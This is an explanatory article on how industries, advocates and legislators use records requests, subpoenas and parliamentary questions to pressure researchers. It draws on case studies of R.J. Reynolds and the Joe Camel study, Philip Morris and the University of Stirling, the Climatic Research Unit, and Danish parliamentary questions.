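# Organised pressure on researchers through parliamentary questions and information requests

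## What counts as organised pressure on researchers?

Organised pressure on researchers is the repeated use of lawful procedures, such as records requests, questions in a legislature, subpoenas and formal complaints, against scientists whose findings threaten somebody's interests. Tobacco companies, chemical manufacturers, pork producers, a state attorney general and members of the US Congress have all used such procedures against researchers. Most of the well-documented cases concern a hazard that the state regulates or may regulate, such as cigarettes, pesticides, greenhouse gases or waste from industrial farms. Research on these hazards can lead to a ban, a tax or a lawsuit, so a single paper may cost or save a company a lot of money.

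*Freedom to Bully* (Halpern, 2015) collects many of the American cases. Halpern wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that defends researchers and also campaigns for open government. He chose the cases to make an argument, so they cannot show how common the practice is, but they give a fair idea of how it works.

Three things must be present for the term to apply. The first is a finding, or a study likely to produce one, that bears on a regulated risk. Halpern's broader account includes a historian who wrote about collective bargaining in Wisconsin and a psychiatry professor whose primate research angered animal rights activists. The procedures worked in much the same way on those two, but no limit on a hazard depended on their results.

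Someone must also stand to lose from the finding. The loss is usually financial, but it need not be. Five researchers who described such attacks in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997, and whom Halpern quotes, listed "strong beliefs" alongside financial interests. It can be hard to identify who stands to lose. In the 1990s a law firm asked the University of Minnesota for fifteen years of an environmental chemist's papers, and nobody ever established who its client was. Physics Today's *Freedom of information requests used to harass scientists* (2011), which summarises the concerns of Paul Nurse, then president of the Royal Society, reports that in climate research, too, outsiders seldom know who pays the people filing requests.

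Finally, the party or its allies must use lawful procedures repeatedly, in a way that burdens the researcher. Death threats and the theft of emails, which some climate scientists have also suffered, are crimes and fall outside the term. One organisation can file many requests itself. An Australian organisation sent its country's climate change department more than 750 information requests, over 95 per cent of all that the department received. Organisers can also recruit other people to file requests. In 1995 the National Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris funded, devoted a whole issue of its newsletter to teaching citizens how to do this. A campaign can also switch from one legal procedure to another. R.J. Reynolds subpoenaed a Georgia researcher's records on children and cigarette advertising, and when a court threw the subpoena out, the company requested the same records under the state's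 open records law.

Such a campaign can succeed even if it finds nothing. In a passage from *Bending Science* (2008) that Halpern reproduces, Thomas McGarity and Wendy Wagner explain that an unfounded accusation can leave a scientist under suspicion for years, until other groups replicate the work, and that every hour spent replying is lost to research. A party that wants the research to stop benefits even from delaying it.

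### The tools

An information request asks for documents under a freedom of information or public records law. In the United Kingdom, anyone may make one, from any country and without giving a reason, as the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Consideration of the applicant's identity or motives*. The public authority that holds the documents has the duty to answer, though its researchers often have to find them. It must reply promptly, and within 20 working days at most, and the ICO warns that a holding letter does not satisfy that duty. If the request is too vague to identify the documents, the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* lets the authority wait for clarification. A requester who is refused can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, then appeal to a tribunal. The early stages can go quickly. In one case published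 by the National Archives, a public body refused a request on 15 February 2023 and confirmed the refusal on review on 28 February, and the Commissioner ruled in its favour on 17 March.

In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, while state laws, whose terms vary, cover state bodies, including public universities. The federal statute (*Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*) gives an agency 20 working days to decide on a request and another 20 to decide an appeal. After that, the requester can sue in federal district court. The court considers the matter afresh and may read the documents in private, and the agency must justify withholding them, according to the text in the National Security Archive's *The Freedom of Information Act*.

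A parliamentary question goes to a minister, who must answer on the record. In the UK, members of either house may ask about anything within a minister's responsibility, including the work of arm's-length bodies, the agencies and advisory bodies that work at some distance from a department. Under the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), departments should aim to answer an MP's ordinary written question within five working days, and an answer is late after ten. These are working targets, and UK Parliament notes that no parliamentary rule sets a date. For a "named day" question, UK Parliament standing orders let the MP set the date, although a department that cannot finish in time may send a holding answer. An MP may table five named-day questions a day. Ordinary questions have no overall limit, but the electronic system accepts only 20 a day from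 each member. A department may decline to answer a written question if the work would cost more than £850, or if disclosure would harm, for example, commercial interests. It must give its reason, and political embarrassment is not a valid one. Researchers have no direct part in this exchange, but a scientist in a government agency may get a call from officials who need facts within a few days.

The US Congress has no equivalent procedure, and a member who wants answers from a researcher writes a letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), an individual member cannot issue a subpoena or hold an official hearing, but may investigate, ask an inspector general to investigate, and publish the results. The member's letter sets no legal deadline, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A letter from a committee chair puts more pressure on the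 researcher, because a subpoena may follow. Even in a voluntary reply, a wilfully false statement in a committee's investigation, sworn or not, can bring up to five years in prison. In February 2015, for example, Representative Raúl Grijalva sent letters to universities about academics on their staff, most of them critics of mainstream climate science. As Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported, he asked who funded the academics and requested drafts and correspondence about their testimony to Congress; he later said that the request for correspondence had probably gone too far.

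A subpoena is a legally binding order to hand over documents or testify. A party to a lawsuit can use one against people who have no part in the case. They must comply by the date on the order or persuade the judge to cancel or narrow it, and they risk being held in contempt of court if they defy it. A subpoena got BP more than 3,000 emails from scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had volunteered to measure the flow of oil from BP's ruptured well in the Gulf of Mexico. Halpern reports that the scientists had already given the company 50,000 pages of data and methods.

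Congressional subpoenas come from committees, and most House chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do so without the consent of the ranking member, normally the senior member from the minority party. According to the Congressional Research Service, private citizens and officials must comply unless they have a valid privilege or another legal excuse. Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison, and Congress can also sue for the documents. Recipients generally cannot contest a subpoena in advance, so a researcher who thinks one is improper has to refuse it and then raise the objection as a defendant.

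An enforcement agency can use a civil investigative demand to order documents before any lawsuit exists. The statute on govinfo allows the US Attorney General to send one to any person who may hold material relevant to a civil antitrust investigation. The text at Justia gives the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, a similar power over unfair or deceptive practices. The demand sets its own due date. Under Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 15*, the recipient of an antitrust demand has up to 20 days to ask a court to change it or set it aside. Objections to a trade commission demand go to the commissioners, according to the Federal Trade Commission. If the recipient does nothing, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Some state attorneys general have comparable powers. In 2010, Ken Cuccinelli of Virginia used a state law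 against defrauding taxpayers to demand the correspondence of the climate scientist Michael Mann.

A misconduct complaint is an accusation that a researcher faked or stole results, or broke the rules that protect human and animal subjects. Anyone can send one to the researcher's employer, the funder or a journal. No general law sets the timetable, so who investigates and how long it takes depend on the rules of the institution and its funders. A researcher who refuses to take part risks losing their job or grant. Some accusers bypass the institution and go public. R.J. Reynolds publicly accused tobacco researchers of fraud while it was also seeking their records.

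Funded criticism means attacks on a study or its author that are paid for by a party with a stake in the finding, whether or not it discloses the payment. Anyone with money can commission it. The researcher has no duty to reply and no deadline, but people may believe a charge that goes unanswered. Funded criticism is hardly a procedure like a subpoena, but it belongs here because it can use material obtained through the other tools. Halpern describes bloggers combing through climate scientists' daily emails released under information laws, and a paid critic can do the same.

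### Whom each tool can reach

In the United States, whether researchers must release their records depends mostly on their employer's legal status. Halpern points out that a public university researcher with a private grant may have to release correspondence that a private university researcher on federal money can withhold. The employer also mattered in Scotland, where freedom of information law applied to University of Stirling research on cigarette packaging and teenagers because the investigators worked for the university, even though a cancer charity had paid for the research.

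| Tool | Government scientist | Public university employee | Private university employee | Staff member of a private nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (US) | Yes, through the agency | Yes, under state law | Only for papers in a public body's files, such as a grant application | Only for papers in a public body's files, such as a grant application |
| Parliamentary question (UK) | Yes, through the minister | Only on matters within a minister's responsibility, such as a public grant | Only on matters within a minister's responsibility | Only on matters within a minister's responsibility |
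| Legislative letter (US) | Yes; the agency may reply | Yes; reply voluntary | Yes; reply voluntary | Yes; reply voluntary |
| Subpoena (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil investigative demand (US) | Doubtful; the federal statutes speak of "any person" | Depends on the statute; Virginia's Supreme Court rejected Cuccinelli's | Yes | Yes |
| Misconduct complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the employer, funder or journal has a procedure |
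| Funded criticism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some information requests have gone to researchers' funders. Industry representatives asked the National Science Foundation for all its records on the work of Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, two historians of the lead industry. The North Carolina Pork Council asked a federal health institute for material on a study of hog farms, after first asking the researcher's university. Private employment therefore only partly protects researchers from information requests, the easiest tool to use, and does not protect them from subpoenas.

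### Oversight or harassment

In 2009 Greenpeace asked the University of Virginia for the grants and correspondence of two academics who disputed the consensus on global warming. By 2011 the American Tradition Institute, from the other side of that dispute, was asking the same university for Michael Mann's correspondence. Agreeing with the requester is not a good enough reason to call one request oversight and the other harassment. The Union of Concerned Scientists has been consistent on this. It joined the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society in voicing concern about Grijalva's letters, although he was asking about academics who were its opponents.

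Courts and regulators mostly do not ask why somebody wants the documents. A British tribunal held in 2007 that the Freedom of Information Act is "applicant and motive blind", and the ICO reasons that a release to one person is a release to the world, so the authority should consider only whether the document is fit for everyone to see. An authority may, however, weigh motive when deciding whether a request is vexatious, which means that its burden or purpose is out of proportion to its value. The rule that comes closest to recognising organised pressure is based on cost. It allows an authority to add up the cost of related requests that arrive within 60 days from people who seem to be acting together or in a campaign, and to refuse them if the total exceeds the legal limit, which is £600 for a government department.

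American courts give Congress even more freedom to investigate. They ask whether an inquiry could serve a legislative purpose and do not examine the committee's motives. The Congressional Research Service notes that even evidence of bad intent has not invalidated an otherwise lawful investigation. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure", but in practice the legislative purpose requirement rarely stops an investigation.

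There is a good reason for this indifference, since an official who could refuse a request because of who sent it would be tempted to refuse the awkward ones. In the 1980s the University of Colorado tried to withhold dozens of documents from the *Denver Post*, which was investigating alleged improper payments from Saudi Arabia to university staff and regents. The newspaper had to win the documents in court. The *Columbia Journalism Review* similarly argues that nobody can easily sort harassing requests from legitimate ones without damaging transparency laws, whose benefits outweigh the abuse. Lucibella, writing for the American Physical Society, reported that when Halpern's report came out, experts at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science could not agree on whether the laws should change at all.

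Intent is hard to prove and may be mixed. A company that doubts a study may want both to check it and to slow it down. The Minnesota requests stopped as soon as a newspaper wrote about them, which hints at the intent behind them, but the client remains unknown. The definition therefore uses stake, repetition and burden, which outsiders can observe more easily, and does not require malice. As a result, it also covers campaigns that deserved to succeed. For example, an environmental group puts organised pressure on a researcher if it files a dozen requests about a toxicologist who vouches for a pesticide, even if it finds that the manufacturer has been paying him.

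## How do information requests and company subpoenas burden a research group?

A request for documents takes a few minutes to write but can take a research group days to answer. Much of that work falls on the people who did the research, because they know which files exist and what is in them.

### From request to publication

Before anyone looks for a document, the university has to log the request and decide which law applies to it. At the University of East Anglia, home of the Climatic Research Unit, one official opened a case file for every request, chose between the Freedom of Information Act and the separate regulations on environmental information, and worked out with the staff concerned whether the university held the material. The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review (2010), which the university commissioned and Sir Muir Russell chaired, concluded that this official may have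 lacked the standing to challenge senior professors who did not want to release material.

The researchers then have to search for the material. The Climatic Research Unit had no central index of its data or software, so a search depended on what each scientist had kept and could remember. Some requests also ask for things that no archive would hold in a tidy form. Physics Today mentions requests to climate scientists for unpublished drafts of papers, with notes explaining every change between versions. Philip Morris International, which wanted the data from a Scottish survey of teenagers, argued that a well-run survey would have its material in one place, and that a slow search would suggest sloppy work. That argument is fair for survey data but weaker for letters and drafts, which few people file so that a stranger could find them.

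After the search, someone must read the documents and decide what to withhold. They may name study participants or contain data that another institution supplied in confidence. The university must give a legal ground for each refusal and, under many exemptions, also weigh the public interest in release. The University of Stirling's explanation for withholding parts of the teenage survey ran to 60 pages, according to *FOI*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a website run by tobacco control researchers at the University of Bath.

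Once a research group releases its files, the requester can publish any extract. In 1991 Joseph DiFranza led one of three studies of Old Joe, the cartoon camel in advertisements for Camel cigarettes, and he later gave his files to the manufacturer, R.J. Reynolds, in response to a subpoena. They included a letter to a colleague about a project idea that would produce "a couple of smoking guns to bring to the national media". Fischer (1996) recounts in *Science and Subpoenas* that the company gave the letter to the press and claimed that it proved bias and fraud. The letter shows that DiFranza wanted publicity and expected a particular result, but not that he invented any data. The University of Massachusetts cleared him after misconduct hearings that a paid consultant to Reynolds had prompted.

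Even genuine extracts can mislead. In 2013 the tobacco company Gallaher ran a newspaper advertisement against plain cigarette packaging. It quoted a UK Department of Health email, obtained through an information request, which said there was no hard evidence that the policy worked. Dimopoulos, Mitchell and Voon (2016), in *The Tobacco Industry’s Strategic Use of Freedom of Information Laws*, report that the Advertising Standards Authority banned the advertisement because the email predated the research and the introduction of plain packs in Australia. The authority kept the ban even though its independent reviewer disagreed with it.

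An answer often leads to another request. If the university releases a document, it may mention others, and if the university refuses, the requester may ask for the evidence behind the refusal. Some organisations also keep asking because they learn from the answers. In 1996 the Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobby group, wrote in an internal plan that requests to state governments were its most useful source of information about its opponents. The institute was targeting ASSIST, a tobacco control trial that the US government funded in 17 states. The health department of Washington, one of those states, received 49 requests for documents about the trial between March and October 1995.

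A subpoena leads to much the same search, but the lawyers on each side usually settle its scope. In December 2001 tobacco companies subpoenaed several American universities for all their research on tobacco or smoking. The order listed more than 40 forms the material might take, including diaries and tape recordings (Daily Bruin, 2002). A lawyer for the University of California said it was virtually impossible to collect everything and began negotiating for a narrower order. North Carolina State University complied. A spokeswoman there told The Daily Tar Heel (2002) that most of the documents were already public and that she saw no real threat to research. The burden of a broad demand therefore depends largely on what a university holds and how much of it is already public.

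### The UK cost limit

The *Freedom of Information and Data Protection (Appropriate Limit and Fees) Regulations 2004* set the cost limit above which a public body may refuse an information request. The limit is £600 for government departments and £450 for most other public bodies, including universities. Authorities must cost staff time at £25 an hour, whatever they actually pay, so the limits equal 24 and 18 hours of work respectively. The ICO used the 18-hour figure in 2025 when it refused a request made to it.

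Hasan explains in *The Searchers* that an authority may count only four activities towards the cost of a request: finding out whether it holds the information, locating it, retrieving it and extracting it from the documents. It may not count reading the documents for confidential passages, consulting the people named in them or writing the refusal. In 2008 the University of East Anglia refused a request for climate scientists' correspondence partly because of the cost of "reading, editing or redaction", according to its log of requests. For a request that covers many personal emails, the uncounted steps could easily take longer than the search.

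Suppose a university receives sixty requests, each needing ten hours of work that counts towards the cost limit. Each request costs £250 on the official scale, well under the limit, so the university cannot refuse any of them on cost unless it is allowed to add them together. Answering all sixty would take 600 hours, or sixteen weeks of full-time work for one person.

| Requests counted together | Hours | Cost at £25 an hour | Over the £450 limit? | Over the £600 limit? |
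|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | £250 | No | No |
| 2 | 20 | £500 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 30 | £750 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 600 | £15,000 | Yes | Yes |

The rule on adding up related requests covers repeated requests from one person as well as requests from different people who appear to be acting together or as part of a campaign. Its 60 days are working days, or about twelve weeks. Each request then counts as costing as much as the whole group, so the university in the example could refuse all sixty. It could not refuse them on this basis if sixty unconnected people asked about sixty unrelated studies. A campaigner could also avoid the rule by sending one ten-hour request every thirteen weeks, although requests that far apart would not be a heavy burden.

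The authority can refuse without first doing the work, since the law requires only an estimate. It must still offer the requester reasonable advice, which may include how to narrow the request, and the requester may then submit a narrower one.

The cost limit gives less help to scientists who study the environment. Requests for environmental information, which would include a lot of research on climate and pesticides, come under separate regulations. The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review points out that an authority cannot refuse these requests purely because of cost. The authority may take up to 40 working days to answer a complex request, and it may refuse a "manifestly unreasonable" one, but then it has to defend that judgement.

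Nobody has good figures for what organised requests cost research as a whole, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. Dimopoulos and colleagues tried to work out what share of requests and costs came from the tobacco industry in Britain and the United States, but found too little data.

### R.J. Reynolds and the Joe Camel study

Paul Fischer, a professor at the Medical College of Georgia, led another of the three Old Joe studies. His team asked 229 children aged three to six to match 22 brand logos to pictures of 12 products. About 30 per cent of the three-year-olds and 91 per cent of the six-year-olds matched Old Joe to a cigarette. The six-year-olds knew the camel about as well as the Disney Channel logo. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the study on 11 December 1991. The following March, the association, the Surgeon General and three health charities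 called for an end to Old Joe advertising that appealed to children.

The next day the chief executive of R.J. Reynolds attacked the studies in *USA Today*. He said Fischer had tested only 23 children, and that the researchers had telephoned parents the night before to ask about cigarettes. Fischer says both claims were false. Fischer's account is that of an injured party, but he cites court papers and letters for the main events.

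On 27 March 1992 Reynolds served Fischer with a subpoena. It came from a Californian lawsuit about missing health warnings on Camel caps and T-shirts. Fischer was not a witness in the lawsuit, and it did not mention his study. The company wanted the names and telephone numbers of all the children in his study, every draft, note and videotape, all correspondence, and the details of the interviewers, consultants and funders. Fischer had promised each parent in writing to keep the children's identities confidential.

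Fischer refused to comply with the subpoena, and the college declined to give him legal help. The state's attorney general, who acted as the college's lawyer, thought the real issue was Georgia's Open Records Act, although Reynolds had not yet invoked it. Fischer hired his own lawyer. A judge quashed the subpoena on 28 April 1992, and on 9 February 1993 the Georgia Court of Appeals agreed that the company had asked for more than it could reasonably demand.

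The college then gave Reynolds another way to get the records. Two weeks after the appeal ruling, the college's lawyer told a local newspaper that the Open Records Act would have required it to release them anyway. Reynolds's lawyers had told the appeal court that they believed the Act did not apply, because no state money had supported the study. Within about a week of the article, Reynolds asked for the records under the Act. Fischer had 48 hours to hand over everything except the children's names. The college's lawyer told him he faced suspension if he refused, and its president said the attorney general would have him arrested.

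Fischer gave the papers to the court for safekeeping, and the court temporarily blocked their release. Reynolds joined the case on the side of the college and the attorney general. In August 1993 the company sent a nine-page list of the documents it wanted. Fischer resigned from the college on 1 December 1993 and went into private practice. On 20 July 1994 a judge ordered the release of the records. A Reynolds lawyer collected them before Fischer learned of the decision, so an appeal would have been pointless.

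The dispute lasted 28 months. Fischer gives no total for his legal fees, but the local newspaper called them "hefty" in a headline. The children's names stayed private because Georgia had amended its law in 1993 to protect research participants. But federal protection weakened. An official at the National Institutes of Health had objected that the college was breaking its agreement to follow federal confidentiality rules. The college replied that the federal government had not funded the study, and the two sides then signed a new agreement that applied the rules only to federally funded research.

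A Reynolds spokeswoman said that the company wanted the names so it could contact the children, because scientists had sometimes claimed to have done research "that … was never done at all". Fabrication does happen, and repeating a study cannot settle whether the original researchers made up their data. But Reynolds could have asked for an independent panel to inspect the records, as Fischer recommends in such cases, and it did not need his correspondence or the names of his funders to find out whether the interviews took place. If it doubted the result, it could also have rerun the test, which Fischer thought would take several weeks and a few thousand dollars. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* also had doubts about the research and commissioned a new study, which found that the Camel campaign was reaching children very effectively, especially those under 13.

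Fischer regards some subpoenas as routine. A drug company that learns of side effects, he writes, may well need a researcher's records to look for another explanation of the patients' symptoms. The subpoena in his own case was broader and only loosely connected to the lawsuit. The courts agreed that it was too broad, but their ruling did not stop a request for the same papers under another law.

### Philip Morris and the University of Stirling

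Since 1999, researchers at the University of Stirling had interviewed about 5,500 people aged 11 to 16 about smoking and tobacco marketing, according to Daily Research News Online's *Fiery Reception for Smoking Data Request* (2011). Their Centre for Tobacco Control Research used the survey in a report, which supporters of a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops cited as evidence.

On 14 September 2009 the law firm Clifford Chance asked the university for all the primary data, questionnaires, interviewers' handbooks and data files, and for details of the sampling and the statistical analysis. It did not name its client. The university answered within a month, releasing some of the material, including most of the questionnaires, and withholding the rest. The firm asked for an internal review, lost, and complained to the Scottish Information Commissioner, who learned that the client was Philip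 Morris International. Scottish law requires a request to name the real applicant, so the Commissioner could not take up the complaint.

Philip Morris sent the same request under its own name on 27 August 2010. The university spent three weeks on it before asking the company to clarify which dates it covered, and then refused it as vexatious. It later estimated that answering would cost £2,908.75, nearly five times the Scottish limit of £600. It also argued that only the researchers could identify the right documents, and that they were a small team with deadlines to meet. To show that Philip Morris meant to disrupt the centre, the university sent the Commissioner articles on how tobacco companies had used information laws in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In New Zealand, tobacco companies and lawyers and public relations firms linked to the industry had sent 84 per cent of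 the 129 requests about tobacco control the health ministry received between 2005 and August 2009.

The Scottish Information Commissioner, Kevin Dunion, ruled against the university on 22 July 2011 in *Decision 142/2011 Philip Morris International and the University of Stirling* (2011). He accepted that the request was a significant burden, but under his guidance a burdensome request is vexatious only if it also lacks a serious purpose, is meant to disrupt, has the effect of harassing the authority, or is manifestly unreasonable. He gave the articles little weight because they concerned other laws and often other requesters, and because they did not cover how Philip Morris had behaved towards Stirling. The company's letters had been civil, and it had made only two valid requests. In *Decision 129/2011 Philip Morris International and the University of Stirling* (2011), he had already rejected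 the university's claim that the other request, about a project on plain packaging, was vexatious.

The Commissioner also criticised the university's conduct. Its question about dates was unnecessary and had delayed its answer. It had not told Philip Morris about the burden until it had finished its internal review, and it had never offered to help narrow the request. The Commissioner noted that the university could have relied on the cost limit from the start. Instead, it called the request vexatious, which required it to prove something about the company's intentions, and lost nine months.

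Philip Morris had told the Commissioner that a display ban would greatly affect its business, and that it wanted to check the survey's accuracy and methods. Its spokeswoman gave a similar reason to Connor (2011), in *Philip Morris seeking confidential research*, and added that the company did not want private information about named individuals. The data were anonymous. Gerard Hastings, who led the research, objected that the teenagers had spoken on the understanding that only genuine researchers would see their answers. He also told The Drum (2011) that tobacco companies would never be allowed to collect such data themselves. These are serious reasons to withhold the interviews, but they do not show that the request was a pretext. The Commissioner ruled only on whether the request was vexatious, and left the university free to rely on other exemptions.

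After the ruling, the university refused again, this time because of the cost. Philip Morris offered to pay, but the university declined. The offer suggests that the company probably wanted more than to drain the centre's budget, although money could not have given the researchers back their time. The Independent, which had exposed the requests, reported in *Tobacco giant drops demand to see research on teenage smokers* that Philip Morris did not reply for 40 working days and that the university declared the correspondence closed in November 2011. The newspaper attributed the end of the requests to the public outcry. In more than two years, the company had received only the material that the university released in the first month.

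### The Climatic Research Unit

The Climatic Research Unit uses readings from weather stations around the world to build CRUTEM, a record of land temperatures. Its critics wanted the station data so they could check the record. Its university logged fewer than ten formal requests about the unit between January 2007 and June 2009, then about sixty in the five days from 24 July 2009.

A refusal set off the wave of requests. On 26 June 2009 someone asked for the version of the station data that the unit had sent to a scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The University of East Anglia replied that it had received the data on terms that barred it from sharing them with non-academics. The university's *A list of all FOI and EIR requests received* shows that several people then sent almost the same request on 24 July. One of them wrote as an academic with a research programme on surface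 temperatures, so the stated restriction should not have excluded him, but the university refused his request too.

Most of the other requests were for the confidentiality agreements, a few countries at a time. One sender forgot to fill in the template and asked about "[insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested]". The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review concluded that the requests were an orchestrated campaign. But the requesters did have a real question, because the university had refused to release data on the basis of agreements that nobody outside it had seen. Asking for the agreements was an obvious way to test the refusal.

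The university could not produce many of the agreements. It said that it could not find the older ones and that the unit had moved offices several times in the 1980s, according to Climate Audit's *Dr Phil, Confidential Agent* (2012). Climate Audit is the blog of Stephen McIntyre, a persistent critic of the unit who had asked for the data himself. The unit put four agreements on its website, and McIntyre says that none of them barred it from giving data to non-academics. The university also told the academic requester that it had no record of any conditions attached to the data when they went to Georgia.

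Phil Jones, the unit's director, later told *The Times* that the law required 18 hours of work on each request before the university could refuse it, and that a staff of 13 had to do this work. At that rate, sixty requests would have taken more than 1,000 hours. Climate Audit's *A “Small Document”* (2010) ridicules the figure, since the unit's main response was a web page of 1,257 words and the four agreements. Jones was wrong about the law, which requires an estimate, not 18 hours of work. The university also answered several of the 24 July requests with the same paragraphs, so the later replies probably took far less time than the first. Neither Jones nor Climate Audit gives a record of the hours worked. The campaign did take up the unit's time, but probably far less than 1,000 hours.

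The university handled the requests for station data under the environmental regulations, which do not allow a refusal purely on cost, so it had to argue that the requests were manifestly unreasonable because the data were available elsewhere. Under the Freedom of Information Act alone, it could probably have added the requests together and refused them on cost.

In November 2009 somebody published about 1,000 of the unit's emails without permission, and another 41 requests followed before the end of the year. The emails led to the Muir Russell review, which in July 2010 reported no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty or rigour and no sign that they had chosen stations to produce a particular result. The review team also showed that any competent researcher could download station data from the original sources and calculate a temperature trend without the unit's help.

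The review found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" by both the unit and the university. The first formal request, in January 2007, was for a list of the weather stations the unit used. The university directed the requester to two large American archives without saying which of their stations the unit used. It promised a list only after he appealed, and took about another six months to send it. The reviewers thought the unit should have published the list with the temperature record.

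The emails also showed Jones trying to keep material from requesters. In 2005 he asked colleagues not to tell anybody that Britain had a Freedom of Information Act. On 29 May 2008 he asked the American climate scientist Michael Mann to delete emails with Keith Briffa, a colleague at the unit, about the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The review called this a clear incitement to delete, but said it had seen no evidence of an attempt to delete material that had already been requested. That seems inconsistent with the university's log, which shows that a requester asked for Briffa's correspondence about the report on 5 May 2008. The same person asked for any documents about Briffa's part in it on 27 May, two days before Jones's email.

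The Information Commissioner's Office was harsher, saying in January 2010 that the university had not dealt with this man's requests as the law required. Deliberately blocking the release of requested information is an offence, but the six-month time limit for a prosecution had passed. In June 2011 the Commissioner ordered the university to release the data it had sent to Georgia, which several of the July 2009 requesters had asked for. The university published nearly all of the station data the following month.

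The Muir Russell review held the Climatic Research Unit partly responsible for the campaign, because its unhelpful answers to a few individuals had helped provoke sixty requests at once. Releasing the information early, the review thought, would probably have prevented much of the trouble. The reviewers also accepted that a similar campaign could overwhelm a small research unit, and urged the Information Commissioner to issue guidance on how to respond to one while remaining open.

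## What can legislators do to a researcher with questions, letters and subpoenas?

Legislators can make a researcher defend a study without contacting them directly. A parliamentary question goes to a minister, and a congressional letter often goes to the head of the researcher's institution. The researcher may have to help with the reply, and any allegation in the question or letter goes on the public record whether or not it is true.

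### How a parliamentary question reaches a researcher

In 2021 a Danish critic, Torsten Skov, attacked a published article on sexism after obtaining its data through access requests to Aarhus University. On 30 June he complained in the newspaper *Berlingske* that nobody was correcting its errors. The next day Morten Messerschmidt, a member of parliament for the right-wing Danish People's Party, submitted a question through a parliamentary committee asking the research minister to comment on Skov's piece and explain why the university did not seem to be responding to the criticism.

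Denmark's ministry for higher education and research (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2021) answered 18 weeks later. The minister, Jesper Petersen, called the matter an academic debate and declined to join it. He quoted a statement from the university, whose managers had also taken no position, because deans and heads of department do not judge scientific disputes. The university added that the authors had already debated Skov on a science website, and that he should take his criticism to the journal.

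The minister and the university were both right not to rule on the study. But the parliamentary record now contains an unresolved accusation of serious errors, and the procedure gave the authors no chance to reply themselves. The authors did not have to do anything, although a university can hardly describe such a dispute without finding out what its researchers did.

Other parliaments have similar procedures, with differences that affect how much a member can do to a researcher.

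| | UK written question | German minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*) | Danish written question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any member of either house | A parliamentary group, or five per cent of members | Any member, alone or through a committee |
| Usual time for an answer | Five working days in the Commons | Two weeks, which the government can ask to extend | Six working days for a member's own question, about four weeks through a committee |
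| What it may contain | A request for information or action, without argument | A preamble with the questioners' views, then any number of questions | A request for facts or for the minister's opinion |

British parliamentary questions may not contain argument, so a hostile member usually has to ask something factual, such as what a project cost. A German parliamentary group can set out its whole case against a project in the preamble to its question, which the Bundestag publishes with the government's answer. A Danish member can ask what the minister thinks of a newspaper article that attacks a field of research.

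A researcher who thinks a member has defamed them in parliament can rarely sue. In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars the courts from questioning what members say in parliamentary proceedings. The Danish constitution requires parliament's consent before anyone can hold a member liable for words spoken in parliament. The German constitution protects members from liability for what they say in parliament, except for deliberate slander.

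American members of Congress have the same immunity, but they can be sued for repeating an accusation outside the chamber. In 1975 Senator William Proxmire gave one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasteful spending to the agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression in monkeys. Hutchinson sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected Proxmire's speech in the Senate but not his press releases and newsletters. Proxmire settled for $10,000.

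### Denmark, 2021

Messerschmidt asked about the sexism article at the end of a longer campaign that he led with Henrik Dahl of the Liberal Alliance, a smaller party on the right. The campaign concerned research on gender and migration rather than a regulated risk, so it was not organised pressure in the strict sense, but it shows what two members of parliament can achieve with ordinary questions.

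On 23 February 2021 Messerschmidt asked the minister, then Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, for her opinion of two newspaper articles, and offered no evidence beyond them. One, whose title translates as "Close the universities' madhouses", named particular research centres and urged her to make the universities act against "radical indoctrination". In her answer, which Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet (2021) published on 3 March, she first wrote that politicians and researchers should keep out of each other's business. She then wrote that it worried her to read about whole fields with an apparently one-track and activist approach, and that she would raise the matter with university leaders.

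Less than a week later, he and Dahl requested a full debate with the minister (an interpellation) on "excessive activism in certain research environments", according to the agenda of the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2021). The minister did meet the university leaders, and she later reported in an answer on the parliament's website that they had agreed it must be possible to talk about a field if its theoretical approach looked too narrow.

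In the debate, Dahl attacked several researchers by name, among them Jakob Skovgaard-Petersen, who studies Islam. On 1 June parliament adopted a resolution by 72 votes to 24. AtGender's *Academic freedom in Denmark* (2021) records that the governing Social Democrats and the main centre-right party voted for it alongside the parties further right. The resolution called on university managements to make sure scientific self-regulation worked, prevent uniformity in research and ensure that nobody disguised politics as science. It also stated that parliament would not decide what researchers study or how.

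Because of that last sentence, the resolution changed no law and cut no budget. The universities still called it part of a "political campaign against certain areas of research", according to Times Higher Education's *Danish academics fear for freedom after MPs condemn ‘activism’* (2021). In a statement on its website, the management of the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU, 2021) backed its researchers and wrote that the politicians had accused them on thin evidence. More than 3,200 people signed an open letter against the resolution, according to The Local.

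A further 262 researchers from one of the fields under attack wrote to the minister that they had experienced harassment, intimidation and self-censorship. Three of the signatories explained why in the University Post article *My students can read that their instructor is totalitarian and pseudoscientific*. Mathias Danbolt, an art historian who leads research on colonialism, objected mainly to the vagueness of the accusations. He said he had to deny being a totalitarian in every discussion before he could get to the research. Nina Grønlykke Mollerup, who studies migration, said she preferred not to research some topics.

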